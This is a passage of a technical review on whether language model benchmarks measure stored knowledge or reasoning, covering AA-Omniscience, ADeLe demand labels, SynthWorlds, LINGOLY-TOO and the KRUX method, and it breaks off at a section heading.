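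The best way to split a training budget between model size and amount of text depended on the skill. The best split for question-answering tests that draw on knowledge used a larger model and less text than the best split for predicting text in general, while the best split for code tests used a smaller model and more text. The training mix had about three times as much factual text as code, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers varied the shares of each at the smallest budget. Knowledge tests still favoured larger models even when the factual text in one mix made up the same share as the code in another.

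This is the strongest evidence so far that size matters more for knowledge than for reasoning, because the researchers changed the size themselves. The evidence on reasoning is weaker because they used code as a stand-in to avoid having to define reasoning, and writing code also takes knowledge of languages and libraries. They also measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer rather than how often it answered correctly. One of their knowledge tests, SQuAD, normally comes with a passage that contains the answer.

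### Knowing a fact and declining to guess

Li's score treats a confident mistake and an admission of ignorance alike. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built AA-Omniscience to separate them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how an automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer closed-book, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark reports three figures:

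accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't get right. Together with accuracy, it determines the net score. The table lists four models from the November 2025 launch, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

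| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5, but its net score is higher because it guessed much less.

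A larger model can hold more facts, but how readily it guesses depends on how its developer trained it, so the net score doesn't follow size. According to the launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger open-weight models tend to be more accurate. Yet Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

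The current edition is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, which drops questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The 12-point gap means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. So the model that knows the most still often guesses when it doesn't know. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A model that small can't know a lot, so its low rate must come from declining to answer.

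Accuracy is the closest of the three figures to knowledge coverage, but it is a lower bound. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and declined or partially answered the other 62%. It may have stored many of those answers but had too little confidence to give them. From these figures alone, its knowledge coverage could be from 16% to 78%. A tester could narrow the range by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer to each.

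### Which tests count as knowledge

Two statistical studies of public leaderboards seem to contradict the idea that size matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) analyses twelve benchmarks and estimates a few hidden skills for each model. It assumes that each skill depends on the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and a constant for its family that accounts for differences such as data quality. In the results, the skill it labels "Reasoning" depends mainly on size and only slightly on the amount of text, while "Knowledge" depends strongly on both.

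The names are misleading, though. "Knowledge" here reflects tests of common sense and basic science: ARC (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag (finishing sentences about everyday situations) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). "Reasoning" covers the mathematics tests but also MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which need far more specialist knowledge, so it is no surprise that this skill grows with model size.

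*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping research team, used an extended version of the same data, with 285 models. It tied each of four skills to a single benchmark in advance. The estimated effect of text was larger than that of size for mathematics (0.77 against 0.43), but smaller for common sense (0.38 against 0.84) and logic puzzles (0.45 against 0.66). Mathematics had depended mainly on size when the tests were grouped differently.

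Cai and colleagues also calculated the best way to spend a given training budget on each skill, but these figures are useful only for showing a direction. With a budget of 4 × 10²¹ operations, their formula recommends a mathematics model of 70 million parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, which would be absurd to build. The formula includes almost no interaction between model size and the amount of training text, so it tends to push one of them to the edge of the range the researchers allowed.

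| Study | Stands for knowledge | Stands for reasoning | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Obscure facts | GPQA Diamond, in part | Recall follows size; GPQA also improves at fixed size |
| Roberts and colleagues | Trivia and similar questions, parts of MMLU | Code | Knowledge favours size; code favours text |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Common sense, basic science | Mathematics, logic, GPQA, MMLU | "Reasoning" depends mainly on size |
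| Cai and colleagues | No separate test | Mathematics, logic puzzles | Mathematics favours text; logic favours size |

MMLU counts as knowledge in one row and as reasoning in another. Cai and colleagues see their results as agreeing with those of Roberts and colleagues because larger models have the advantage on question-answering tests in both studies. But this comparison treats logic puzzles as tests of knowledge. None of the twelve leaderboard benchmarks is a closed-book test of obscure facts, so neither leaderboard study can confirm or contradict Li's result.

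### Small models that reason well

If recall needs storage and reasoning can be compressed, some fairly small models should reason well and know little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters, fits this description. Jackson and colleagues report that it did well on Artificial Analysis's general index, which then combined ten tests, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and coding, but no test of pure recall. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, however, was close to Claude 4.5 Haiku's 16%, while GPT-5 scored 39%.

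This model, which reasons well without having the facts, is the counterpart of the memory patient KF. But one such model doesn't rule out a resource artefact, because recall might fall faster than reasoning as models shrink. Li's trends over time are better evidence, because GPQA scores rose at a fixed model size while recall barely changed. Better training methods, or something else that changed between 2023 and 2026, can therefore improve reasoning without improving recall much.

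Sternberg's test of separate modifiability also requires a change that improves recall without affecting reasoning. Increasing model size does not do this, because larger models also do better on GPQA. The evidence from size therefore satisfies only half of the test.

The mismatch between size and general ability has since become more striking. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models, noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. On Li's questions, GLM-5.2 scored 72%, and Li's calibration line predicts about 47% for a typical model of 27 billion parameters. If the line holds for Qwen 3.8, it trails GLM-5.2 by about 25 percentage points in recall but only one point on the index.

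However, that 47% is predicted from size, and the index now includes knowledge questions. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, AA-Omniscience has been part of the index since version 4.0. A small model could limit its losses on that part by declining to guess, so its index score is a poor measure of how many facts it knows. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience would be a better measure.

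## Labelling questions by the knowledge and reasoning they need

The last two sections compared scores on whole benchmarks, and their conclusions depended on which benchmarks counted as knowledge and which as reasoning, with MMLU counted as both. Researchers can avoid this problem by rating how much knowledge and how much reasoning each question needs. They then give the questions to many models and look for the level of knowledge and the level of reasoning at which each model starts to fail.

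### Rating every question on 18 scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, labelled questions by the knowledge and reasoning they need on the largest scale, with the test set ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). *Nature* published the study in April 2026. ADeLe contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each of which defines one demand and describes its levels from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three example questions per level.

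Five rubrics cover knowledge: natural sciences, social sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences such as medicine and law, and everyday knowledge. Eleven cover abilities, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and verbal comprehension. Two more cover features that make a question harder without requiring more knowledge or ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume is how long a competent person would take to answer it. A nineteenth label gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

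The levels for most kinds of knowledge follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. To make the scales comparable, the researchers tried to set the levels so that roughly one person in 10ˡ⁻¹ could answer a question of level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the levels. For each question and each rubric, it reasoned step by step and then gave a whole number from 0 to 5, which produced 289,944 labels. These are some of its labels for a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

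| Scale | Level |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 |
| Abstraction | 0 |

The question therefore needs graduate-level medicine, undergraduate natural science, middle-school mathematics and a moderate amount of logic.

Because the labeller, GPT-4o, is a language model, five of the researchers checked its work. Three of them rated each of 900 questions, and they met to settle large disagreements. Their final levels matched GPT-4o's at 0.86 on an agreement index where 0.7 usually counts as good. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also tried other labellers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74.

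Some disagreements were still large. GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilization 4 for applied science, while the human raters gave it a 0, perhaps because they counted it as biology. Language models trained on similar text may share mistakes, so the human check is better evidence than agreement between models. But the human raters co-wrote the study, and outsiders might have read the rubrics differently.

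### Reading an ability from where a model fails

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the questions, from an early OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters to o1, which had reasoning training. For each scale, they calculated the share of questions a model got right at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to those shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 4.3 on natural sciences, so it should get more than half of the level 4 questions right and fewer than half of the level 5 questions.

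A question can be easy on one scale and hard on another, so the curve for each scale uses only questions that have no higher level on any other scale. Llama's natural-science curve uses 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. The medical question counts only towards the applied-science curve, at level 5.

Unlike the factors in the second section, a model's ability on these scales doesn't change when a new model joins the comparison, and it depends little on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the 699 hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

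One weakness of this method is that it can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. A model that knows the medicine but makes an arithmetic mistake gets the medical question wrong, which lowers its applied-science score. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives a similar example. A model with ability 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. The failure counts against its formal-science score, even though it is strong in formal sciences, and doesn't affect its natural-science score.

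Ties cause a similar problem. If a question has level 4 for both logical reasoning and mathematical knowledge, it counts towards both curves, so one mistake lowers both scores. This probably happens often in mathematics, where hard problems tend to need a lot of both. Problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, for example, are mostly at level 4 or 5 on both. Across ADeLe as a whole, however, questions that need more social-science or everyday knowledge tend to need less quantitative reasoning. Very few questions in ADeLe are high on one scale and zero on all the others, so the researchers couldn't use only those.

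### What the labels show about benchmarks and models

Many benchmarks measure something different from what their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also rated fairly high on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time contained only low-demand questions, so they can't distinguish between strong models.

The labels also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. MATH500, a set of competition problems, mostly needs level 2 or 3 reasoning. In the OlymMATH benchmark, the easy half is mostly at level 3 and the hard half is mostly at level 4. A 14-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek's R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. If the model's reasoning ability lies between levels 3 and 4, the curve predicts a sharp drop, and neither score alone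 shows that the model can or cannot reason.

Extra difficulty doesn't always come from reasoning, however. RIMO is a benchmark of olympiad problems in two versions, one asking for a number and the other for a proof. The RIMO paper interprets the lower scores on proofs as a sign of weak mathematical reasoning. According to the labels, the proofs needed only slightly more reasoning but much more skill at writing and at monitoring one's own thinking. The graders also marked the two versions differently.

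Zhou and colleagues then compared how size, chain of thought and distillation relate to each scale. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Of the five distilled models in the study, one was OpenAI's o1-mini and the other four had learned from R1's chains of thought.

- Knowledge scores depended mainly on model size, and they were lower for the small distilled models.
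- Models that reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, and on picking out relevant information. This was true even of a distilled model with 7 billion parameters.
- The same models did better on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, but only about 300 questions covered this.

Some of the profiles cross, with very large models scoring higher on knowledge and distilled reasoning models scoring higher on reasoning. Overall, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model got 74.8% of the questions right and the 405-billion-parameter Llama got 68.3%. Crossed profiles like these are the evidence of separability by profile that the leaderboard studies mostly lacked. They are weaker evidence of separability by cause, because the distilled models and Llama also differ in developer and pretraining data.

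Among both the Llama models and those distilled from R1, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on nearly all the scales, including knowledge. But Li found that recall rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The two results may be compatible, because ADeLe's knowledge levels follow the school curriculum, where even graduate-level facts appear in many textbooks, while Li's harder questions were about things that appear in few texts.

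ADeLe also has no questions labelled above level 5. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses scores for 21 models and finds that, on every group of scales, at least one model exceeds that level. Scores above 5 are therefore extrapolations.

### Predicting answers to new questions

If the labels capture what makes a question hard for a model, they should predict which questions it will get wrong. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical predictor on the 19 labels and compared it with predictors that used other information. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a question the model got right a higher probability of being answered correctly than one the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

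| What the predictor uses | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 labels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

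The labels do best on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the features that other predictors learned from the text often stop working. All 19 labels together score 0.75, but a single rating of overall difficulty gets about four-fifths of the way from chance to that score. So good prediction is only weak evidence that the labels measure separate abilities.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

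The researchers also tried formulas that need no training. For each scale, they converted the gap between the model's ability and the question's demand into a probability of success, then combined the probabilities. Averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.74. Their geometric mean, which ranks questions as multiplying them would, also gave 0.74, and a formula between the two gave 0.76. These results don't favour multiplication, as in cᵏ × rⁿ, over addition.

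### Splitting medical questions into two groups

A simpler approach is to sort questions into those that need multi-step reasoning and those that a model can answer by recalling facts. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this, based on PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text. Experts validated the approach. Across 11 widely used biomedical benchmarks, only 32.8% of the questions needed multi-step reasoning.

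Six models, three biomedical and three general-purpose, consistently did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 56.9% on knowledge and 44.8% on reasoning.

This doesn't show that HuatuoGPT-o1 is worse at reasoning than at recall, because the reasoning questions may be harder for other reasons. They may be longer, or their wrong options may be more tempting.

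Reasoning questions also need facts. Suppose each knowledge question needs one fact, each reasoning question needs one equally hard fact, and the model never guesses. The formula then gives c = 0.569, and the model must complete the reasoning correctly 79% of the time, since 0.448 / 0.569 = 0.79. If each reasoning question needed two such facts, even perfect reasoning would give a score of only 0.569² = 32%. The model scored 44.8%, so guessing must have helped or the facts must have been easier, but we can't determine which from the two scores alone.

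Stronger evidence would be a cross-over, in which one model beats another on the knowledge questions and loses to it on the reasoning questions.

Thapa and colleagues also started the models' answers with incorrect statements that raised doubts. The accuracy of MedReason, another medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and biomedical reasoning models lost the most accuracy on the reasoning questions. This is some evidence that the classifier picks out a real difference between the questions, since an early error can make every later step of a derivation wrong.

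### A label describes the question, not the solution

Even a perfect labeller can only rate what a question seems to need, and a model may answer it some other way. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the hypothetical example of a question that asks for the exact distance between two remote villages and supplies documents with other distances and angles. The question seems to need reading and geometry, but a model that already knows the distance can answer without either. The reverse also happens, as when a model works out New York's time zone from London's instead of recalling it.

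ADeLe's atypicality scale should identify some memorised answers. But GPT-4o, which assigns the labels, doesn't have access to another model's training data, so the label is only an estimate of how common a question is. SciReas-Pro, which the next section covers, instead selects questions by thinking effort.

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of models to test which abilities the models use. They defined ten abilities, including long-term knowledge recall, deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who checked a sample picked the intended ability 92% of the time.

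For each ability, the researchers estimated how much the model's error on its questions would change if they set each parameter to zero. They then zeroed the 1.024% of parameters that mattered most, choosing only from the layers that process each fragment of text separately, and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

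An impact of 1 means that the damage reduced the model to guessing, and 0 means that it made no difference.

Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, depended most on recalling long-term knowledge and understanding how things in a passage relate. Quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect. On LogiQA, a logic test that supplies everything the model needs, disabling knowledge recall raised the score by one or two points. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible wrong answers, although a gain that small could be chance.

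It is doubtful that the damage was specific to each ability. The table shows Llama's scores after the researchers disabled two of the ten.

| Test | Original | Without contextual recall | Without quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.3% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions (short factual questions) | 17.9% | 12.0% | 13.6% |

Disabling the parameters for quantitative reasoning had an impact of 0.04 on the maths test and 0.24 on the factual one. Kim and colleagues take results like this to mean that factual questions draw on many abilities. But few factual questions need arithmetic, so it seems more likely that disabling these parameters harmed the model generally. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters would help test this. The three models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may distribute abilities across their parameters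 differently.

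## Removing or supplying the facts a question needs

Labels can't show what a model uses to answer a question. A more direct test keeps the reasoning the same, varies which facts are available to the model, and measures how much the score changes.

Testers can supply the facts, which leaves only the reasoning term in the formula cᵏ × rⁿ. They can also remove facts by rewriting a question so that nothing the model learned in pretraining applies to it. A closed-book score should then fall to zero, so the tester has to supply the needed information in a form the model has never seen. The drop in score from the familiar version to the unfamiliar one estimates how much the model relied on what it already knew. A milder version of this method replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above."

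The reverse comparison gives the same facts to a model with reasoning training and one without it. Any difference in their answers should then come from how they use the facts.

### A real world and its fictional copy

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two small encyclopedias, one about the real world and one about a fictional world with the same structure. They took a connected network of about 161,000 facts from Wikidata and, for the fictional version, had a language model rename every person, place and organisation. A city's new name had to sound like a city, and related names had to change together. Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. They also moved every date 39 years later, which keeps events in order.

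A model then wrote the fictional articles from the renamed facts, and swapping the real names back in produced the real articles. Writing the fictional version first stops the model from adding facts from its own knowledge, because it has none about Metronis. To check for leaks, the researchers told a model that each fictional article was a real one in disguise and asked it to guess the subject. They removed every article whose subject it guessed correctly, which left over 6,000 articles in each world.

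They then wrote 1,200 matched pairs of questions, each of which needs two to four linked facts from different articles. This is one pair:

| | Real world | Fictional world |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born? | Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born? |
| First hop | Vancouver | Metronis |
| Answer | George Vancouver | Altheon Metronis |

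The "knowledge advantage gap" is the score on the real questions minus the score on the fictional ones. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| What the model can use | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, fictional | Gap | Gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own parameters | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| One search of the articles | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
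| Searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Ten articles, including all those needed | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

The fictional closed-book score is almost zero, so the renaming worked. The real scores give a rough estimate of knowledge coverage. GPT-5-mini scores 88.1 when given every fact and 21.6 without them, which suggests it can recall all the needed facts for about a quarter of the questions. With three facts per question, that would make c about 63%.

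OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also scored 21.6 closed-book, but with the ten articles it scored 73.6 on the real questions. It scored 82.8 on the fictional questions, and both scores were below GPT-5-mini's. Like Models A and B, the two models score the same on a closed-book test but differ once they have the facts.

Allowing one search widened the gap for both models in the table, but this seems to be largely because the search tool found fewer of the needed articles in the fictional world. For GPT-5-mini, the tool's first five results included 56% of the needed articles in the real world and 45% in the fictional one. The tool uses a language model to index the articles, so it may work better with familiar names. When the models were given all the needed articles, the gap disappeared.

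Gu and colleagues also had models go from one article to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of the real tasks and 19.8% of the fictional ones when it saw only the links, and in 52.3% and 30.6% when it could also read the articles. Even with the full text, all six models scored 9 to 22 points lower on the fictional tasks.

A question about Ryan Reynolds's birthplace specifies which facts to look up, but a model following links has to find its own route, and knowing more facts can help it choose its next step. One model, looking for the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so its page probably linked to pages about Brussels, although no article it had visited mentioned Belgium. This is another way c and r are not independent.

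### Respelling a language

In the Ryan Reynolds question, a model has to know the facts or be given them. Other questions contain everything a solver needs, and prior knowledge is only a shortcut. The UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, sets problems of this kind. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the grammar and translates something new. A model that already knows Welsh can solve a Welsh problem without this reasoning.

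Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, closed off this shortcut by respelling the languages. Turkish, for example, has a suffix like the English "-less" whose vowel depends on the vowel before it. After e or i it is -siz, and after o or u it is -suz. A respelling has to keep such pairs of vowels together, or the solver can't find the rule. This illustrative respelling replaces e and i with o and u, replaces o and u with ö and ü, and changes the consonants:

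| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | ot |
| without a house | evsiz | otmul |
| salt | tuz | pül |
| without salt | tuzsuz | pülmül |

The respelled suffix still follows the rule, with -mul after o and -mül after ü, but knowing Turkish no longer helps. Experts wrote a separate set of respelling rules for each of 82 problems. They kept people's names and any borrowed words solvers might need to recognise, and removed the names of the languages and where people speak them. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved every problem.

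The benchmark has 1,203 questions and 6,995 sub-questions, counting the original problems and up to six respellings of each. Answers are marked correct only if they match exactly. The strongest of the 15 model variants scored about 59% on the original problems, and the best score on the respelled ones was 48%, by GPT-5.

Several results suggest that lost knowledge causes at least part of this drop:

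- When the researchers deleted the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original sub-questions right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. It had translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh with nothing to work from.
- Scores fell most on widely spoken languages, by 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the fall grew significantly with the number of speakers.
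- Scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that the organisers had not yet published online, so models can't simply have been remembering the answers.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each model using only the version of each problem it did worst on, which cut GPT-5's score to 29%. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But taking the worst of several attempts lowers any score that varies by chance. A model that had a 50% chance of getting each version of a one-part problem right would score under 2% by this measure.

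### Whether unfamiliar text is harder in itself

A model might do worse on rewritten questions because strange words are harder to process, not because it has lost useful knowledge. The drop in performance would then overstate how much the model relied on its knowledge.

This doesn't seem to be a problem for fictional names. When given the ten articles, all four models with reported scores did 2 to 10 points better in the fictional world than in the real one. Gu and colleagues suggest that real-world knowledge distracts models from what the articles contain. Errors in the real questions might also contribute. One real question printed in the paper asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which looks like a fictional name that the researchers forgot to change back.

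Respelling a whole language is a much bigger change. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, who each got either an original or a respelled version. People scored 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. On the same problems, the models' average fell by 8.6 points, and the reasoning models' average by 5.8. Since the reasoning models lost about as much as people did on these problems, the strange spelling alone could explain their loss. The comparison is imprecise, though, because each group had only about 86 people if they were split evenly.

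Respelling also creates a difficulty that only models have. They read text in chunks called tokens, which usually correspond to common sequences of letters, and respelling breaks familiar words into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this effect on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by putting a dash between all the letters.

| Spelling | Normal text | Dashes between letters |
|---|---|---|
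| Original | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Respelled | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The dashes didn't improve the respelled score, so the paper concludes that tokens don't explain the drop. This seems premature, because the dashes lowered the original score almost exactly as much as respelling did, so breaking up familiar tokens may be enough to cause the whole drop. The dashes may also have stopped Aya from recognising the languages, in which case the drop reflects a loss of knowledge. With every score below 9%, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

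Scores on the rewritten questions in both benchmarks still depend on general knowledge. A model trained on text about Turkish vowels can look for a similar pattern in a respelled language, and a model answering questions about the fictional world can use the facts that cities have namesakes and universities have students.

### Giving one model the facts from another's solution

Supplying facts is simple when the tester wrote the question from a list of facts, as Gu and colleagues did. For most exam questions there is no such list. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, get one from a stronger model's working. (This is a different Li from the one who built the Incompressible Knowledge Probes.) Their method, KRUX, has three steps:

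1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answers a science question and writes out its chain of thought.
2. R1 then goes through that chain of thought and lists the general facts in it as separate sentences, leaving out the details of the question. The researchers call these sentences knowledge ingredients.
3. A smaller model gets the ingredients, followed by the original question.

The smaller models were Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The researchers also trained three versions of each to imitate R1's chains of thought, one on about 462,000 maths problems, one on about 512,000 science and technical questions, and one on both. The maths problems teach long reasoning without adding many scientific facts.

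To compare these versions, they assembled SciReas, a set of 15,567 questions that need both knowledge and multi-step reasoning, taken from ten public science benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen on SciReas | Llama on SciReas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 31.3% |
| Science | 40.5% | 35.3% |
| Maths | 42.0% | 35.5% |
| Both | 42.8% | 38.6% |

Training on maths alone helped at least as much as training on science. The models may have become better at calculating, or better at using scientific facts they already had. KRUX can help distinguish these explanations because it controls which facts the models see.

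The researchers used KRUX on three of the ten benchmarks. On GPQA and LabBench, a set of biology laboratory tasks, R1's ingredients raised the plain models' scores by 9 to 15 points. This put them 4 to 6 points ahead of the best reasoning-trained models, which did not have those ingredients. The paper describes this lead as at least 10%, which is true only in relative terms. Li and colleagues conclude that getting the right facts is a major bottleneck. But on MMLU-Pro, the plain Llama scored 60.5% with R1's ingredients, while the version trained on both sets scored 63.8% with its own, so training helped more than R1's facts on that benchmark.

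Reasoning-trained models also gained from R1's ingredients. On GPQA, the comparison looks like this, with each model's own ingredients as the baseline:

| Model | With its own ingredients | With R1's ingredients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | 34.2% | 47.2% | 13.0 |
| Qwen, trained on both sets | 40.8% | 54.5% | 13.7 |
| Llama, plain | 29.1% | 43.6% | 14.5 |
| Llama, trained on both sets | 39.4% | 54.7% | 15.3 |

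Given the same facts, the trained models still lead the plain ones by 7 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama. This is evidence that training improved how the models use facts as well as which facts they come up with. On LabBench, however, the maths-trained Qwen did no better than the plain one.

If facts and reasoning multiply, as the formula assumes, the trained Llama with R1's ingredients should score 43.6 × 39.4 / 29.1 = 59%, but the table shows 54.7%. The formula predicts too high a score in five of the six such comparisons across the three benchmarks. This could happen if reasoning training also helps models recall facts, because the ingredients would then supply some facts that the trained model could already recall.

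### Facts the plain model already had

To test whether training helps recall, Li and colleagues gave the plain models ingredients from their maths-trained versions. These helped more than the plain models' own ingredients. On MMLU-Pro, the plain Qwen's score rose from 59.0% to 63.7% and the plain Llama's from 47.7% to 53.9%. On GPQA, Qwen's score rose only from 34.2% to 36.9%.

The maths training could have added new facts, so the researchers turned each ingredient into a multiple-choice question and tested both versions. On the GPQA ingredients, the plain Qwen got 72.3% right and the maths-trained one 73.0%. In the other three comparisons, the scores were also within two points of each other. The training had apparently not added these facts, but it had made the models better at bringing up useful ones, much as *Thinking to Recall* found for models with reasoning turned on.

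This is good evidence that training can improve recall without adding to the facts a model has stored, but it doesn't show that the plain models knew the facts that helped. They got 18% to 29% of the quiz wrong, and picking a fact from a list of options is easier than producing it. A cleaner experiment would supply only the facts that the plain model had got right on the quiz.

### Whether the ingredients are only facts

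R1's ingredients come from a worked solution, so they may also show the smaller model how to solve the problem. The paper gives an example from a question about doubling a quantity and converting cups to gallons. One of R1's three ingredients is a fact, that a gallon is 16 cups. The other two are steps of the solution: doubling means multiplying by two, and converting to a larger unit means dividing. This is like adding to the Tokyo question that you subtract the difference to find the time in a place further behind.

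Another example is a GPQA question about a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene. It asks which of four structures the therapy does not involve: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. R1's ingredients include the statements that R-loops are not directly involved in the relevant process and that polyA tails are unrelated to it. A model given these statements can narrow the four options to two without knowing any biology. One of the ingredients from the plain Qwen's working is that the therapy doesn't involve R-loops, which is an answer to the question.

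Li and colleagues checked the ingredients from 100 chains of thought and found none that gave away any part of the answer. Given these examples, their standard was probably too lenient. They acknowledge that the gains are an upper bound, because the ingredients also narrow down what a model has to consider. Even a list of pure facts would do this, by singling out the few relevant things among the many the model knows.

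Their own results provide some evidence of this. When they had a Qwen 3 model extract the ingredients from R1's working, the plain Qwen gained 8.5 points on GPQA instead of 13.0, and the plain Llama gained 10.5 instead of 14.5. Both extractors worked from the same chains of thought, and the researchers judged that neither left out anything essential. If the gain came only from the facts, it should have been about the same with either extractor.

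So KRUX probably overstates how much missing facts hurt the smaller models' performance. It may also understate the benefit of reasoning training, because ingredients that contain some of the reasoning steps leave less for a good reasoner to work out. *SynthWorlds* avoids much of this problem, since only two to four of the ten supplied articles are relevant and the model has to pick them out. Mixing in ingredients from other questions would make KRUX more like *SynthWorlds*.

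### Selecting questions by thinking effort

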